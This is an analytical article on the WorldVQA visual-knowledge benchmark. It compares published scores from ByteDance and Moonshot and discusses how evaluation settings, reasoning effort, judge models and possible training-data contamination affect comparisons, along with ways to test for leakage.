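ByteDance announced the Seed2.1 models on 23 June in *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026). LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark scores, cites the Seed2.1 model card as the source of the 53.0% score. ByteDance's product page lists the same score, without the "w. Tool" label that appears on some other results.

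The margin of error is about 1.8 points, so the updated Seed2.0 Lite could be slightly above or below 50%, while Seed2.1 Pro is clearly above it.

Nobody appears to have published WorldVQA scores for several leading models of late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta has reported 49.4% for one of its models, according to LLM Reference, but that model used tools.

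### Changes within ByteDance's results

Scores published by the same company are the safest to compare, because it is more likely to have used the same settings throughout. ByteDance has tested successive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, starting by rerunning three launch models.

OpenAI's scores in these tests rose from 26.3% for GPT-5.2 to 30.2% for GPT-5.4 and 34.6% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's barely changed, from 36.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 35.9% for Opus 4.7. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.1 points lower than the older Gemini 3 Pro, a gap slightly larger than its 2.5-point margin of error. It also scored below the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

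Although Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro on WorldVQA, it scored about a point higher on SimpleVQA and MMMU-Pro in ByteDance Seed's tables. It may have declined to answer more of WorldVQA's questions, which would lower its accuracy even if it could name just as many things. ByteDance doesn't report how many questions each model declined, so this can't be checked.

ByteDance's models show that a larger model isn't always better at naming things. In February, Seed2.0 Mini beat the larger Seed2.0 Lite by 3.6 points on WorldVQA, though it scored 4 points lower on MMMU's university problems. The ByteDance Seed model card doesn't explain the difference. By late April, the updated Lite had gained 6.2 points and overtaken Mini.

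### What ForceAnswer changes

Moonshot doesn't define ForceAnswer on its *Kimi K3* page. The name suggests that a model must answer even when it would normally decline, perhaps because the prompt tells it to. If a model answers every question, its accuracy, correct given attempted and F-score are equal.

Forcing models to answer should help those that decline most often. If a model's forced guesses were right as often as its other answers, its accuracy would rise to its old "correct given attempted" score. But models probably decline questions they find harder, so the real gain would be smaller. Based on Kimi's launch figures, forcing answers would have added up to 4.8 points to accuracy for GPT-5.1, 1.5 for GPT-5.2, 1.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

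GPT-5.5 is the only model in the table with a score on both versions. It scored 34.6% on the standard test and 38.5% on ForceAnswer. For forced guesses to explain the whole difference, GPT-5.5 would have to have declined at least 10% of the standard questions, since 34.6 divided by 0.90 is about 38.5. Of the 16 launch models, only GPT-5.1 declined that often, so differences between ByteDance's and Moonshot's settings may also have contributed.

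Moonshot's choice of ForceAnswer doesn't obviously favor its own models. At launch, Kimi K2.5 declined fewer questions than GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, so forcing answers would have helped the GPT models more. The variant probably gives a better measure of how many things a model can name, but it gives no credit for declining questions the model can't answer.

### Ranking models across the two tests

GPT-5.5 is the only model in both ByteDance's and Moonshot's tables, which makes it hard to compare Seed2.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5. Seed2.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by 18.4 points in ByteDance's test, and Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 18.2 points in Moonshot's. If every model scores 3.9 points higher on Moonshot's version, as GPT-5.5 did, Seed2.1 Pro would get about 56.9% on it, roughly the same as Fable 5.

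But the increase may have come from GPT-5.5 declining fewer questions. If Seed2.1 Pro almost never declines, forcing it to answer would leave its score near 53%, nearly 4 points behind Fable 5. The published scores are consistent with either result. One company would need to run both models with the same settings to find out which is better.

The choice of rivals also affects how large a lead looks. In ByteDance Seed's June table, Seed2.1 Pro is 8.7 points ahead of its closest competitor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table omits the older Gemini 3 Pro, as is normal in a product launch, but including ByteDance's earlier result for that model would have cut the lead to 5.5 points.

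Most of the scores come from a company with its own model in the comparison. Moonshot ranked its Kimi K3 second to Claude Fable 5, which is some reassurance that it didn't design the test to favor its own model. A developer whose model did badly on WorldVQA could still choose not to publish the score.

### How much the settings matter

Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before answering, varies between the tests. Moonshot used the "max" setting for four of the five models it tested and "xhigh" for GPT-5.5. ByteDance lists Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as "High" in its April table, but gives no effort levels in its June table.

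Min and colleagues found that thinking can help a model name what it sees when it leads the model to an identifying detail. In one of their examples, two keys beside a bearded man in a painting identify him as Saint Peter. A model that describes only the man's robe and the dim room may choose the wrong painting. But a model can't reason its way to a name it has never learned, such as a bird's.

To test this, Min and colleagues used naming questions that four models answered correctly only some of the time. They took a model's reasoning that had ended in a wrong name and inserted a clue just before the first wrong guess. The model then continued from that point eight times. The clue raised accuracy by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1 points.

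The experiment shows that models can fail to use names they have learned, but it doesn't show that higher effort would produce the same gain, because the clues came from another model that had been given the answer.

Min and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models to look for such clues, leaving out every training picture whose subject appeared in the test sets. The smaller model's WorldVQA score rose from 17.5% to 19.0%, and the larger one's from 20.5% to 22.3%. Part of a later model's higher score could therefore come from better use of existing knowledge rather than from learning more names. WorldVQA limits such gains, because the researchers found a usable clue in only 30.4% of the pictures.

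The number of runs seems to matter less than the choice of questions, which creates a margin of 1.8 points. Min and colleagues ran the test eight times, and each original model's score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so a single run would usually fall within a point of the average. *Kimi K3* reports averages of three runs, which would usually fall within about 0.6 points. Larger models may vary by different amounts.

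The judge model is also unknown for some scores. Moonshot doesn't name the one it used for ForceAnswer. In describing its picture tests, ByteDance names a judge for another benchmark, MTVQA, but not for WorldVQA. Min and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

Moonshot labels Claude Fable 5 "w/ fallback" when reporting its score, which indicates that another model may have answered some requests in its place. Fallbacks affected 35% of Fable 5's tasks on a long coding test. Moonshot doesn't give a figure for WorldVQA, though naming birds and temples seems much less likely to trigger a fallback.

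Min and colleagues report a score of 20.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 17.7% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B at launch. The newer score covers only the 1,874 English questions and comes from a different judge. Without results for both models on the same questions, it isn't clear that the smaller model knows more names.

ByteDance's reruns of the launch models came within two points of Moonshot's scores, so two companies can get similar results despite unstated differences in settings. Such differences alone are very unlikely to explain a 20-point gap between tables. A gap of two or three points is too small to rank models that different companies tested.

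### Whether later models have seen the answers

Moonshot published 3,000 questions with their pictures and reference answers, so a later model may have trained on them. This leakage, or contamination, can raise a model's score without making the model better at naming anything outside the test.

The dataset's labeling adds to the risk. EvalScope uses the questions for testing but lists the dataset's only split as "train", the usual name for training data. A company that automatically collects splits with that name could train on WorldVQA by mistake. EvalScope's documentation also prints the Greek Hound question with its answer.

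*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that training on huge amounts of web data makes it increasingly likely that a model has seen a benchmark's pictures or captions. Moonshot replaced widely copied pictures, but this can't protect the test from models trained after it put the new pictures online.

A leak of the text alone would usually do little harm, because many pictures share a question but have different answers. The risk is greater when a question has distinctive wording or when a company downloads the whole dataset.

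Even a small leak could produce some of the gains in the table. Suppose a model can name half the things in the test without memorized answers, and has memorized the answers to 180 questions, or 6% of the test. It would have got about 90 of those right anyway. The other 90 would raise its score from 50% to 53%, about the difference between Seed2.0 Pro and Seed2.1 Pro.

Leakage is unlikely to explain Seed2.0 Pro's score of 49.9%, because ByteDance dates that version to 15 February, only 12 days after Moonshot released the test. If Seed2.1 Pro can name at least as many things as Seed2.0 Pro without leaked answers, leakage accounts for at most about 3 points of its 53.0%.

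Seed2.0 Lite's WorldVQA score rose by 6.2 points between February and late April, and its score on the older SimpleVQA rose by 5.5. A leak of WorldVQA alone wouldn't explain the SimpleVQA gain. Both gains could come from broader knowledge of what things look like, but new training data might also have included questions from both tests.

Claude Fable 5 scored 17.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on ForceAnswer. If the two models knew the same names, Fable 5 would need to have memorized about 29% of the test to produce that gap. Greater knowledge more plausibly explains most of the difference, but the scores can't rule out that Fable 5 memorized a smaller share of the test.

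### How to test for leakage

The most direct check is to search a model's training data for the test pictures. *MindVLM* (2026), a study of picture captioning, did this for LLaVA-v1.5, whose makers published a list of the pictures used in one stage of its training. The training data included 232 of the study's 1,000 test pictures, but the model scored slightly lower on those than on the rest, so there was no sign that memorization helped. Outsiders can't do this for closed models because their makers keep the training data secret.

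*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) used another method, the Data Contamination Quiz, which needs only the model's answers. The model must pick a benchmark's original question out from among reworded copies. A model that does so much more often than chance has probably seen the original. The study found negligible contamination in its own questions. The quiz would work poorly on WorldVQA because much of the wording is so ordinary that a model might recognize it from elsewhere.

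WorldVQA's odd reference answers, such as "Cat-rabbit" and "direct-mail advertisement", could reveal a leak. If a model repeatedly gave Moonshot's unusual wording, that would be hard to explain unless it had seen the answers. There may be too few such questions, though, to measure how much a leak had raised the score.

A researcher could measure the effect by collecting new pictures of the same things and asking the same questions. A model that had only memorized Moonshot's photograph of a Chestnut Shortwing should do worse on a new photograph of the bird. The researcher would have to leave out logos, because a new picture of a logo is almost identical to the old one.

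The researcher would also need to test a model released before WorldVQA, in case the fresh pictures were harder. Suppose the older model scores 45% on the original pictures and 42% on the fresh ones, while a newer model scores 55% and 46%. The older model's 3-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the fresh pictures are. The newer model drops by 9 points, so about 6 points of its original score may come from having seen the test.

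New pictures of the same things would miss some effects of a leak. A model trained on the public dataset might learn to recognize the birds in it, even in new photographs, but its score would still exaggerate how well it recognizes other rare birds. Detecting that would take a private set of questions about different things, written by the same method.

A private question set would need to be large. With 500 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 4.4 points, too wide to detect a 3-point effect reliably. Testing closed models would also mean sending the questions to the companies that run them, so the set would stay private only if those companies didn't keep the questions for training.

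Another option is to keep replacing the questions. Huang and colleagues released the tools they used to collect *Worldwide LiveVQA*, so others can gather questions about material newer than a model's training data. This works well for news events but less well for birds and temples, since a new photograph of an old temple tests knowledge that may already be in the training data.

Nobody appears to have published a leakage test for WorldVQA. Min and colleagues removed the test's subjects from their own training pictures, but they started from Qwen models that Alibaba had already trained on other data. Their precaution makes the gains they measured more credible, but it doesn't show whether leakage raised the original models' scores.
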